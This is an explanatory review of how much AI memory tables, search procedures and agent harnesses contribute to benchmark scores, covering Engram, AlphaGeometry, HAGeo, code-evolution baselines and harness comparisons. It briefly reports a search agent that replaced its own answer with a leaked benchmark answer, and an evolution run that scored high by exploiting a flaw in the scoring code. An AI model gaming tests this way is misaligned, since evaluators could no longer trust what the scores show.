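Training with the table improves reasoning more than recall. It added 5.0 points on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 0.2 on PopQA, which tests factual recall. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the processing that the table saves. An ordinary model can take about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one particular person. A table can supply a familiar phrase in one step, which leaves the later layers free for other processing. In support, they found that the internal states at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the comparison model.

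If that is right, the suppression test's result has another possible explanation. The table's keys are short phrases, not facts, so without the table the network may fail to recognise the name in a question. It then can't use information about that person, even if that information is stored elsewhere in the weights. A reading test depends less on recognising the name, because the passage supplies the relevant information.

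An editing experiment shows that the table can at least control the answer. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed facts by rewriting only the table's vectors. On CounterFact, a standard test of such edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the edited questions and 97.0% of rephrased ones, while its score on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. On questions that combine several facts, including the new ones, it was nearly three times as accurate as with the best rival editing method. This doesn't prove that the old fact was in the table, since a strong enough signal from the table could override a fact stored elsewhere.

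### Recalling facts and combining them

Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, tested recall and reasoning separately in a small artificial world. The facts link invented entities, as in "A's employer is B" and "B's home city is C". A single-fact question requires one link. A two-hop question, such as "What is the home city of A's employer?", requires the model to find B and then use it to find C. Niu scored two-hop questions on combinations not in the training data.

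The model passes its input through the same few layers four times and consults a shared memory of 128 small expert networks between passes. Niu then deleted random parts of those experts in five trained copies of the model:

| Share of memory deleted | Single facts right | Two-hop questions right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 80.7% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 79.1% | 2.0% |
| 75% | 11.6% | 0.1% |

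After the first deletion, the model could still recall almost every fact but had lost about a third of its ability to combine them. Missing facts can't explain that loss. If the model still recalls each fact 99.7% of the time, it should recall both facts in a two-hop question about 99.4% of the time, so its two-hop score should hardly have fallen.

The result separates recalling facts from combining them, but not in the way the cognitive core would need, because damage to the fact store made reasoning fail before recall. One plausible explanation is that deletion slightly degrades every fact. A degraded fact may still be good enough to answer a direct question that appeared word for word in training, but not to serve as the input to another step. If so, reasoning is a more fragile use of the same memory rather than a separate part of the network.

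Damage outside the memory also affected both abilities. Zeroing the feed-forward layers of the main network reduced the two-hop score to 0.1% and single-fact recall to an average of 20.6%, though recall ranged from under 1% to 62% across the five copies. Niu also zeroed the router, which selects the experts to consult and is about 0.15% the size of the memory. Recall fell to 1.3%, even though every expert was intact. The facts were still there, but the model couldn't access them. The same could be true in Engram's suppression test.

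The result depends on how the memory is switched off. The network recalled 33% of single facts when the memory's output was blocked, but only 2% when the experts inside the memory were zeroed. A similar network trained without a memory recalled 99.8%, so the task did not require one. Niu does not claim that these results apply to models trained on natural language or to systems that retrieve documents.

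### When the store already holds the answers

An open-book score can also rise because the store contains the test. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes this from the more familiar problem of test questions in the training data. A model trained before a benchmark was written can still find the answers online while taking it. Benchmarks made from real events have the same weakness. If the task is to fix an old software bug, the actual fix may be online.

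In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often three Perplexity search agents retrieved benchmark answers online. One of their tests was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark with its answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, the agent worked out its own answer, saw that it differed from the one in the dataset, and gave the dataset's answer instead.

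The agents did better on the leaked questions than on the rest, but the leaked questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the leaked questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, this changes the overall score by half a point at most, which matters only when the leading systems' scores are very close.

Hugging Face is only one site. In another run, the researchers limited the search to pages from before the release of Humanity's Last Exam. Scores on the benchmark were lower than with unrestricted search but well above those with no search, so pages published after the release had helped. Some of those pages may have repeated the questions, and others may have been legitimate new sources. The date filter was also imperfect, because some pages lack the information it relied on.

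Older tests leak much more. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions. Search raised its score from 72.5% to 87.3%. It was right about 97% of the time when it found the answer, and 84% when its searches turned up benchmark-related links but no leaked text. If it would otherwise have answered 84% of the leaked questions correctly, leaks account for about 3 of the 15 points gained.

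Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation at 4%, on 149 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They detected an explicit answer for only 3 of those questions, which could add 2 points at most, so copied answers alone can't easily explain the inflation. The 4% matches the difference between the score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and the score on the 77 whose searches found no suspicious links (20.8%), but those 77 may just have been harder. Blocking the sources and rerunning the same questions, as Han and colleagues did, is a better test.

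Models trained to retrieve have a related problem, because their database may contain near copies of the test text. Feldman and colleagues measured CO-LMLM's perplexity on general web pages that they had held out of training. The model did poorly with a database built from Wikipedia and much better after they added entries from web pages, bringing the total to 2.2 billion entries. Better coverage of the subject could explain the improvement, but so could near copies of the test pages, since web pages often repeat one another almost word for word. Removing the near copies and measuring again would show how much of the gain remains.

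An evaluator can also make the opposite error and credit search for what the core remembers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests for this with questions about facts from the previous 90 days, in the format of BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, every model scored under 2% closed-book on the new questions. With search on, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people found the two sets about equally hard. So on BrowseComp, many searches probably just checked an answer the core already had.

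### Do knowledge and reasoning come apart?

Closed-book scores also depend on reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared models with their reasoning mode on and off and counted a question as solved if any of several attempts was right. Reasoning raised the score, and the advantage persisted or grew with more attempts, so reasoning did more than make lucky answers more frequent. Some facts were in the weights but hard to reach without intermediate steps. Less capable models benefited more from reasoning.

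So the separation is partial. Dates, names and similar facts can move into a database with little harm to a small model's language skills, if training prepares the model for it. Experiments have not separated reasoning from memory in the same way. Reasoning failed in Niu's networks when the fact store was damaged, and it improved in Engram when the model gained a better fact store. Neither result refutes Karpathy, who wants to keep some basic knowledge in the core and never proposed cutting memory out of a finished model.

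A fairer test of his idea would train two cores of several billion parameters on the same text, with specific facts masked for one of them. Both would then get reasoning problems with every necessary fact in the prompt. If the masked core did equally well, its reasoning wouldn't depend on having memorised those facts. Repeating the test with more and more general knowledge masked would show how much of it a core needs to reason.

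## What does the network add when a search procedure does the deducing?

Programs that play board games or prove theorems can get much of their strength from trying thousands of possibilities, so a network that makes poor guesses on its own may still be part of a strong system. Testers can remove the search and measure how well the network does alone, or they can keep the search and replace the network with something simpler, such as random guesses. In olympiad geometry, some results from the second test suggest that the network adds less than expected.

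### Board games and absorbed search

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned Go without studying human games. Its network gave each legal move a probability, *p*, and gave the position a value, *v*, its estimate of the final result. A tree search used these numbers to decide which continuations to explore, and then picked a move. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports Elo ratings of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for the network alone. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one.

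Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. The network alone was still a strong player. For comparison, AlphaGo Fan, which used search to beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144.

The gap measures what search adds during a game, but search had also shaped the network. In training, the program played against itself and simulated 1,600 continuations before each move. The share of simulations that went to each move gave a second set of probabilities, π, which was usually better than the network's own. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

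(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

where *z* is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and the sum runs over the legal moves. The published formula also includes a small penalty on large weights. The second term pulls the network's first guess towards the moves that the search preferred. The next search then starts from a better guess, and the cycle repeats. The network's 3,055 is therefore partly a product of search, and removing search from the finished program understates its contribution, as with HRM's refinement loop.

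In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that relies on search. They collected about 15 billion evaluations at 50 milliseconds each, or roughly 24 years of searching. The trained network scores each legal move without looking ahead and plays the one with the highest score. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster strength, but only 2,299 against other programs. It also tended to make no progress in completely won positions, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among its top moves there.

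The finished chess player uses almost no search, so there is little search to remove in an ablation. But the network learned its skill from search, and building another one would require Stockfish or something like it.

### How AlphaGeometry divides the work

In Go and chess systems, the network and the search both choose moves. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a deduction engine does all the proving and the network only suggests additions to the diagram. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

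Suppose a triangle has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine first derives everything it can from the given facts by applying geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y" and doing algebra on angles, lengths and ratios. If this doesn't reach the goal, the network proposes an extra point, such as D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have matching sides, so the engine can deduce that the angles at B and C are equal. On harder problems the two components alternate, and a beam search keeps the most promising sets of extra points.

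The network has 151 million parameters and was trained without human proofs. Trinh and colleagues ran the engine on nearly a billion random diagrams and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Some proofs used points that weren't needed to state the conclusion, and these became training examples of useful extra points. The process produced 100 million theorems, 9 million of them with extra points. The network therefore learned from the engine's output, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the results of its search.

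| Configuration | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules only | 7 |
| Geometric rules, with human-designed heuristics for extra points | 9 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| Full engine, with human-designed heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, network trained only on proofs with extra points | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, network without the final training on those proofs | 23 |
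| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The network adds 11 problems to the full engine and 7 to the engine with heuristics. Replacing it with GPT-4, a far larger general model, loses nearly all of the gain, so the specialised training mattered. In the system that solved 21 problems, the network had not trained on the 91 million proofs that need no extra points, and it proposed worse points as a result. Trinh and colleagues infer that the network has to learn what the engine can do with extra points in order to propose good ones.

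The heuristics add two problems to the weaker engine and four to the stronger one, so better deduction may make extra points more useful. But a difference of two problems is too small to establish an interaction, and the paper doesn't report results for the network with the weaker engine.

Trinh and colleagues tried to match compute budgets. They gave the heuristic baseline 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half per problem. AlphaGeometry kept up to 512 branches, took 32 proposals from each and searched up to 16 points deep, so by my calculation it could try at most about 230,000 constructions per problem. With only 8 branches, it still solved 21 problems.

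### Better baselines

One of the rivals that AlphaGeometry beat, Wu's method, had performed below its best. Wu's method, from the 1970s, turns a diagram into polynomial equations and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. It doesn't produce a proof that a person could easily read. Trinh and colleagues reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems, with a limit of 48 hours per problem.

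In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) could translate only 26 of the 30 problems by hand for an existing program that uses Wu's method. The program solved 15 of them on a laptop, 14 within five seconds each and the other in three minutes. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's deduction engine together solved 21 without the network. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that the full AlphaGeometry had missed, so Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry together solved 27.

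In December 2025, Duan, Liang and colleagues presented a larger challenge in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Their system, HAGeo, keeps the general design of AlphaGeometry but removes the network. It first runs its own deduction engine. If that fails, it makes up to 4,096 attempts, each with a fresh set of extra points chosen in six rounds.

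The system solved 25 problems with points chosen at random and 28 with the heuristic. The heuristic version calculates the coordinates of everything in the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as a midpoint that lies on a circle or three lines that meet at one point. It then picks at random from the points it finds. Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, an unproved assumption that three points lie on a line, so they credit AlphaGeometry with 24 solved problems.

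| Date | Best system without a network | AlphaGeometry | Network's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| April 2024 | 21 | 25 | 4 |
| December 2025 | 28 | 24 | −4 |

AlphaGeometry's network was the same throughout. The original heuristic baseline had plenty of compute, but its fixed rules could generate only certain kinds of point, however long it ran. Matching compute budgets is therefore not enough for a fair comparison if one system can't use its budget well.

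### The engine changed too

HAGeo has no neural network, and its engine also differs from AlphaGeometry's. It took an average of 1.75 seconds on the 30 problems, compared with 42.77 seconds for AlphaGeometry's engine on the same machine. It can also handle two names for the same point, a common trick in hard proofs that AlphaGeometry's engine doesn't allow.

A network that guesses better saves less time when the deduction engine is fast, because the system can test thousands of guesses quickly. On 64 processor cores, 4,096 runs take about two minutes at 1.75 seconds each and about 46 minutes at 42.77 seconds each. The real times are longer because extra points slow both engines down.

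To separate the network's contribution from the engine's, testers need to run both kinds of proposal on the same engine. Two later systems help with this. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to AlphaGeometry with a faster engine, larger networks and several search trees that share the facts they prove. It solves all 30 problems. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GenesisGeo*, built their own engine and a network with 2 billion parameters that can also take the diagram as input. They reimplemented HAGeo's heuristics and ran them on several engines, including AlphaGeometry2's.

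| Engine | No extra points | Heuristic points | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 14 | 18 (fixed rules) | 25 |
| HAGeo | 15 | 28 | not reported |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| GenesisGeo | 16 | 26 | 29 |

In all three rows with both results, the network solves more problems than the heuristics, by 7, 5 and 3. HAGeo's win over AlphaGeometry therefore shows that good heuristics with a fast engine can beat a network with a slow one, not that networks are useless for this task. The missing entry in the second row would be the most useful one to fill in.

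However, the networks probably had more compute. Zhu and colleagues' heuristic search ran the engine up to 8,192 times, while the settings of their network search allow about 34,000 proposals, though they warn that the two budgets aren't directly comparable. AlphaGeometry2 ran several networks on Google's specialised chips. Some of the networks' remaining lead could come from this extra searching.

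The test is also small. If HAGeo's heuristics solved the same 25 problems as random points and three more, a difference at least that lopsided would arise by chance a quarter of the time. Every modern system in the table solves at least 25 problems using some kind of extra points, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

### Harder problems

Duan and colleagues collected 409 olympiad-level problems that users of a Chinese mathematics platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The average rating is 3.47, compared with 2.85 for the original 30. The table shows how many problems were solved, with up to 2,048 attempts allowed for random and heuristic points.

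| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 7 | 65 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

The gap between random and heuristic points is 59 problems on the larger set, compared with three on the original 30. Quadrupling the number of attempts raised the random score to only 218 and the heuristic score to 287, so more attempts are a poor substitute for choosing sensible points when the problems are harder.

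AlphaGeometry's score of 177 needs more caution. Duan and colleagues cut its search from 512 branches to 16 so that it would finish within an hour and a half on one 64-core machine. The comparison is fair for someone who owns such a machine, but it counts the engine's slowness against the network. Zhu and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry solved only 112 problems on nearly the same set, with more branches but less depth and a one-hour limit. The 65-problem gap between these two AlphaGeometry runs is larger than the gap between HAGeo and random points.

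GenesisGeo offers the better comparison because the engine stays the same. On the larger set, excluding five problems that AlphaGeometry's language can't express, the engine solved 270 problems with points chosen by heuristics, 270 with points from the text-only network, and 278 when the network had access to the diagram. On a separate set of 95 IMO problems, the figures were 59, 59 and 63. So the text-only network did no better than a short list of rules about midpoints and intersections, even though it probably had more compute. The network and the rules may have solved different problems, in which case combining them would solve more than either alone, but the totals can't show whether the problems differed.

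Surprising proofs aren't good evidence of a special contribution from the network either. Chervonyi and colleagues report that geometry experts saw superhuman creativity in many of AlphaGeometry's solutions. By Zhu and colleagues' count, AlphaGeometry2 used 13 extra points to solve a problem from the 2008 olympiad, one of the hardest in the original 30. HAGeo, which has no neural network, solved it with two extra points, both feet of perpendiculars.

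### Removing the search

AlphaGeometry2 also allows the opposite test, in which the network and engine stay and the search goes. Its engine alone solves 16 of 50 IMO problems, and the full system solves 42. Chervonyi and colleagues report how many of the other 26 the system solves with less searching, which gives this sequence:

| Configuration | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Engine alone | 16 |
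| With the network's most likely proposal | 18 |
| With 32 sampled proposals, no search tree | 25 |
| With one search tree | 38 |
| With several trees and several networks | 42 |

The network's first proposal is rarely enough to solve a problem, and the tree search raises the number of problems solved more than the 32 sampled proposals do. Without the engine, the network can't write a complete proof, although most of its individual steps are valid or at least true. As in Go, these figures don't measure the engine's contribution to the network's training. They also include no comparison with random points at each level of search, which would show whether the network's advantage is that it needs fewer attempts.

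The same question arises when language models search for programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs, scores them, and prompts a language model to improve or combine the better ones. It has improved several mathematical bounds. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) explains that the method suits problems where a program can build a solution and a scoring function can grade it. A bound found this way might depend heavily on the evolutionary process, or the language model might have found it without that process if prompted enough times.

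*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of this kind, with two simple alternatives. One asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring high scorers. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem.

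Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the version with earlier programs did so on six. Because ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, one unlucky run could have changed these counts. The simple methods also used only the strongest Gemini 2.5 model, while ShinkaEvolve mixed in cheaper ones. But the results were similar on ten optimisation tasks with 50 programs each, where both simple methods won eight.

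How people set up the problem often mattered more than the search. For one inequality, where a lower number is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. Hints in the prompt also mattered. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve found the best known arrangement in all three runs with its usual expert advice, but in only one of three without it. If only one system in a comparison receives expert advice, the prompt writer's contribution would be mistaken for an effect of the search.

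Simple sampling has limits. On ten machine learning competitions, independent sampling matched or beat a specialised system on only two, while the version that showed the model earlier programs did so on six. Building on earlier programs evidently helps on these tasks, even without selecting the best ones. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central one. The two simple methods each reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, but AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

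A test on software for mobile networks favours evolution more clearly. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) gave each method 64 proposals from the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and repeated each search ten times. Evolution kept improving as it used more proposals, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few. The ranking can also depend on the budget. *Evolution or Illusion* (2026) found that the ranking of evolutionary methods changed when they got more independent starts. The extra starts also produced a program that scored over four times as high as any earlier one, but only by exploiting a flaw in the scoring code.

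Few developers run such comparisons. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 systems that improve their own code or settings for recommendation and ranking. None had been compared with a random search on the same budget.

### The mathematics of late 2026

The most impressive results of late 2026 were published without ablations. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt per problem.

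A single prompt leaves little room for a mathematician to steer the work, so these results are strong evidence that the system was sufficient for the problems it solved. They provide less evidence about the core, because after one prompt a system can still write a very long chain of reasoning, run code or make many attempts in parallel. A proof checker can also act as part of a search, by rejecting failed attempts until one passes. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. Checking that code establishes that a theorem is true, but not how many attempts the proof took.

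The 372 problems are about 9% of those the model received. There was so little elicitation that the model's failure on the rest is only weak evidence about its limits.

Google DeepMind's result from 2 December, a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, has the opposite strengths. The conjecture concerns the statistics of class groups, which are objects in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* describes a team of AI agents that used an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems.

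This shows what the core, the agents and a mathematician can do together. It doesn't show that the core needed the others, or that they would have succeeded with a weaker core. Pagano's guidance could have ranged from occasional encouragement to the kind of reformulation that mattered so much in the tests by Gideoni and colleagues. To separate their contributions, DeepMind could give the same core the problem in a single prompt with the same total compute, run the agents without Pagano, and run a weaker core with the same agents and advice. The cores would need to have been trained before the proof appeared and have no internet access. One theorem gives only a yes or a no for each version of the system, so the test would also need a set of comparable problems.

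OpenAI's 4,000 problems are a better basis for an ablation, provided that the testers don't rerun only the 372 that the system solved. A problem that the system solves on 30% of attempts may be among those 372 by luck, and the system would fail most reruns of it even with nothing removed. The testers should draw a random sample from all 4,000 and run the intact system again alongside each reduced version.

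## How much of an agent's score comes from its harness and tools?

Most commercial agents run a loop in which the harness prompts the core for one action, carries it out, returns the result to the core and repeats. Few use a tree search like those in the geometry programs. Researchers have tested how much the harness contributes by running the same cores in different harnesses. Their estimates range from almost nothing to nearly half of the best score.

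### One pass through the loop

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. The harness sends the core general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the bug report. The core replies with a request, such as a command that runs the program's tests. The harness runs the command, adds the request and the command's output to the text, and sends it all back to the core. The core might then request the file that caused the error. The loop ends when the core submits a fix or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

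The core keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the history each time. If the instructions and tool descriptions take up *P* tokens and each step adds *d* tokens, then over *n* steps the core reads about

*nP* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens, leaving aside the bug report. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so long runs are expensive even in a light harness.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured *P* at 16,600 tokens for Claude Code, 7,000 for the open-source harness OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent, which gives the core a single command-line tool. Yet with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the core, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three, because it took 141 steps compared with Claude Code's 104. By the formula, the extra steps outweigh Claude Code's longer instructions once each step adds more than about 360 tokens.

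Richer harnesses add to this loop. Some make the core write a plan before it acts. Before every action, Triframe, a harness from the evaluation group METR, uses the core as an adviser that suggests a strategy, several actors that propose actions, and several raters that compare the proposals. Claude Code runs a plain loop but can start sub-agents, separate copies of the core with their own histories, to search code or plan the next steps. Many harnesses summarize the history when it nears the limit of what the core can read, and some use files as a longer-lasting memory. A harness can also retry failed calls, or prompt the core to continue when it stops too early.

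### The same core in different harnesses

Much of the public data comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. It also compares a specialised harness with a general-purpose one on two benchmarks. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published computational papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small set of software bugs.

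Some later HAL results show much larger gaps. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% on CORE-Bench Hard with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own harness, and 77.8% with Claude Code. Donahue found a median gap of about 16 points across 64 pairs of public results that share a model and a benchmark. This probably overstates the typical effect, because some pairs compare a model's lowest-scoring system with its highest-scoring one.

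In February 2026, METR tested the same core in Claude Code and found no gain. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes about half the time. It compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a plain loop like the one above, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. It used the bootstrap, which recalculates the results on many random resamples of the data, to estimate the effect of chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is significant, though Codex may have been slightly worse than Triframe.

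The baselines probably explain part of this contrast. Claude Code solved 16 more of the 45 tasks than CORE-Agent, but we don't know how many more it would have solved than a plain ReAct loop. Token limits are a less likely explanation, since quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed METR's result. METR also points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while its own tasks involve no user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering the user more help.

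The baseline also makes it harder to interpret the largest gap in a study of GAIA, the benchmark for general assistants. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. One harness was a plain ReAct loop, one had the model write a plan and then carry it out, and one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

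Starace compared a statistical model that allows an interaction between harness and core with one that doesn't. If there were no interaction, the test statistic would average 8. It was 82.95 (*p* < 0.0001), so the effect of the harness depends on the core.

The largest gap between harnesses was 28 points. It occurred on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role harness, while GPT-5.5's best and worst harnesses were only 6 points apart. Among the three Claude models, the strongest gained the most on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

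The 28-point gap reflects tools as well as structure, because the ReAct agents had a web browser while the others had a search tool and a text editor. All the models also ran with their reasoning mode off, so a planning step may have supplied some of the thinking that this mode would normally provide. The 28-point figure also excludes the many attempts that failed because of an API fault, mostly in the two structured harnesses. If they count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Excluding them is reasonable, but the fault occurred when agents fetched web pages, so it may have removed harder questions more often.

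*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger grid of ten models and seven harnesses on 274 practical tasks, such as updating records and preparing reports. No harness was best for every model. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harnesses was 5.0 to 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. The tenth, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, another open-source harness. Goose was the best harness for two other models, so the low score was due to the pairing rather than a general weakness of Goose.

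### How much would a second run have changed?

Yao and colleagues ran each combination once per task, so some of the gaps they found may be due to chance. Liu and Han measured how much results vary by chance by rerunning systems unchanged. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest bugs, changing the harness altered the outcome for 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning with the same harness. Changing the model altered the outcome for 26%.

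Small benchmarks are especially unreliable for measuring a harness's effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by 26.7 points on customer-service tasks, but this was a difference of only four tasks out of 15. Liu and Han calculate that even with 45 tasks, a test would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a 5-point difference about 80% of the time.

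They therefore also ran four of the models on 445 easier bugs. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses, the 90% interval ruled out a gap of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions are about 20 times as long.

Some pairings did show real differences. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer of the 445 bugs than the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompts the core to continue when a response reaches its limit, but OpenCode doesn't, and 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended this way. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest bugs, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs.

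OpenCode was also Qwen3.8-27B's best harness in Harness-Bench. The same model and harness can therefore be the best of seven on one set of tasks and the worst of three on another, depending on the tasks and perhaps on settings as small as a response limit.

### Does the harness change the cost more than the score?

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the ICML machine learning conference, reported small differences in accuracy between harnesses but large ones in token use. The study ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 points across the harnesses, and the 95% interval for the largest gap ran from 0 to 18 points. (The paper's breakdown of failures gives slightly different counts, which would make the largest gap 10 points.) With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million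 tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose, which used 28,142.

Most of that 40-fold gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens. Goose's figure averages out to about 750 tokens per turn, which is probably too few for the instructions that all three harnesses shared, let alone the history that a harness must resend. Goose reported only a single total, which may leave out some of the repeated input. Vats and Golev list token accounting among the possible causes, though they consider the ratio robust. In Harness-Bench, Yao and colleagues counted all the tokens that passed through the API, and Goose averaged 249,000 per task against OpenCode's 331,000, though Goose cost slightly more. The tasks and models were different, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a ratio of 40 rather than 1.3.

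Liu and Han found smaller cost differences. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 bugs, the most expensive harness cost only 3% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hardest bugs, the most expensive cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. Over two runs on those 45 bugs, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts at 4.28 yuan per solved task, and OpenCode succeeded in 36 at 1.36 yuan. The extra spending may have produced a few more solutions, but the difference could be due to chance.

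Gundlach and colleagues found the 100-fold savings by comparing curves of the best accuracy each harness reached at each price on HAL. The points on two curves can come from different models, so the savings may not be due to the harness alone. A specialised harness might let a cheap model match an expensive one in the general-purpose harness, and the saving would then include the difference between the models' prices. A buyer who can choose both the harness and the model can get the full saving, but someone who has to keep the same model will probably save less.

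Kapoor and colleagues report a ninefold cost gap between two systems whose accuracy on a set of web tasks differed by only two points. GPT-5 in a harness called SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577. Because both the model and the harness differed, the comparison can't show how much the harness contributed to the gap.

### What a share of variance measures

Gundlach and colleagues also concluded that harnesses explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do. They first predicted each system's accuracy from the logarithm of its price and the benchmark it ran on. They measured accuracy *a* on the logit scale, log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Price and benchmark accounted for about half of the variation (adjusted R² = 0.519). Adding a separate term for each harness then improved the fit more than adding one for each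 model.

This result is about value for money and doesn't show that the harness matters more than the model. Stronger models usually cost more, so including price in the regression already accounts for part of the difference between models and leaves less for the model terms to explain. A comparison of raw accuracy could give a different result.

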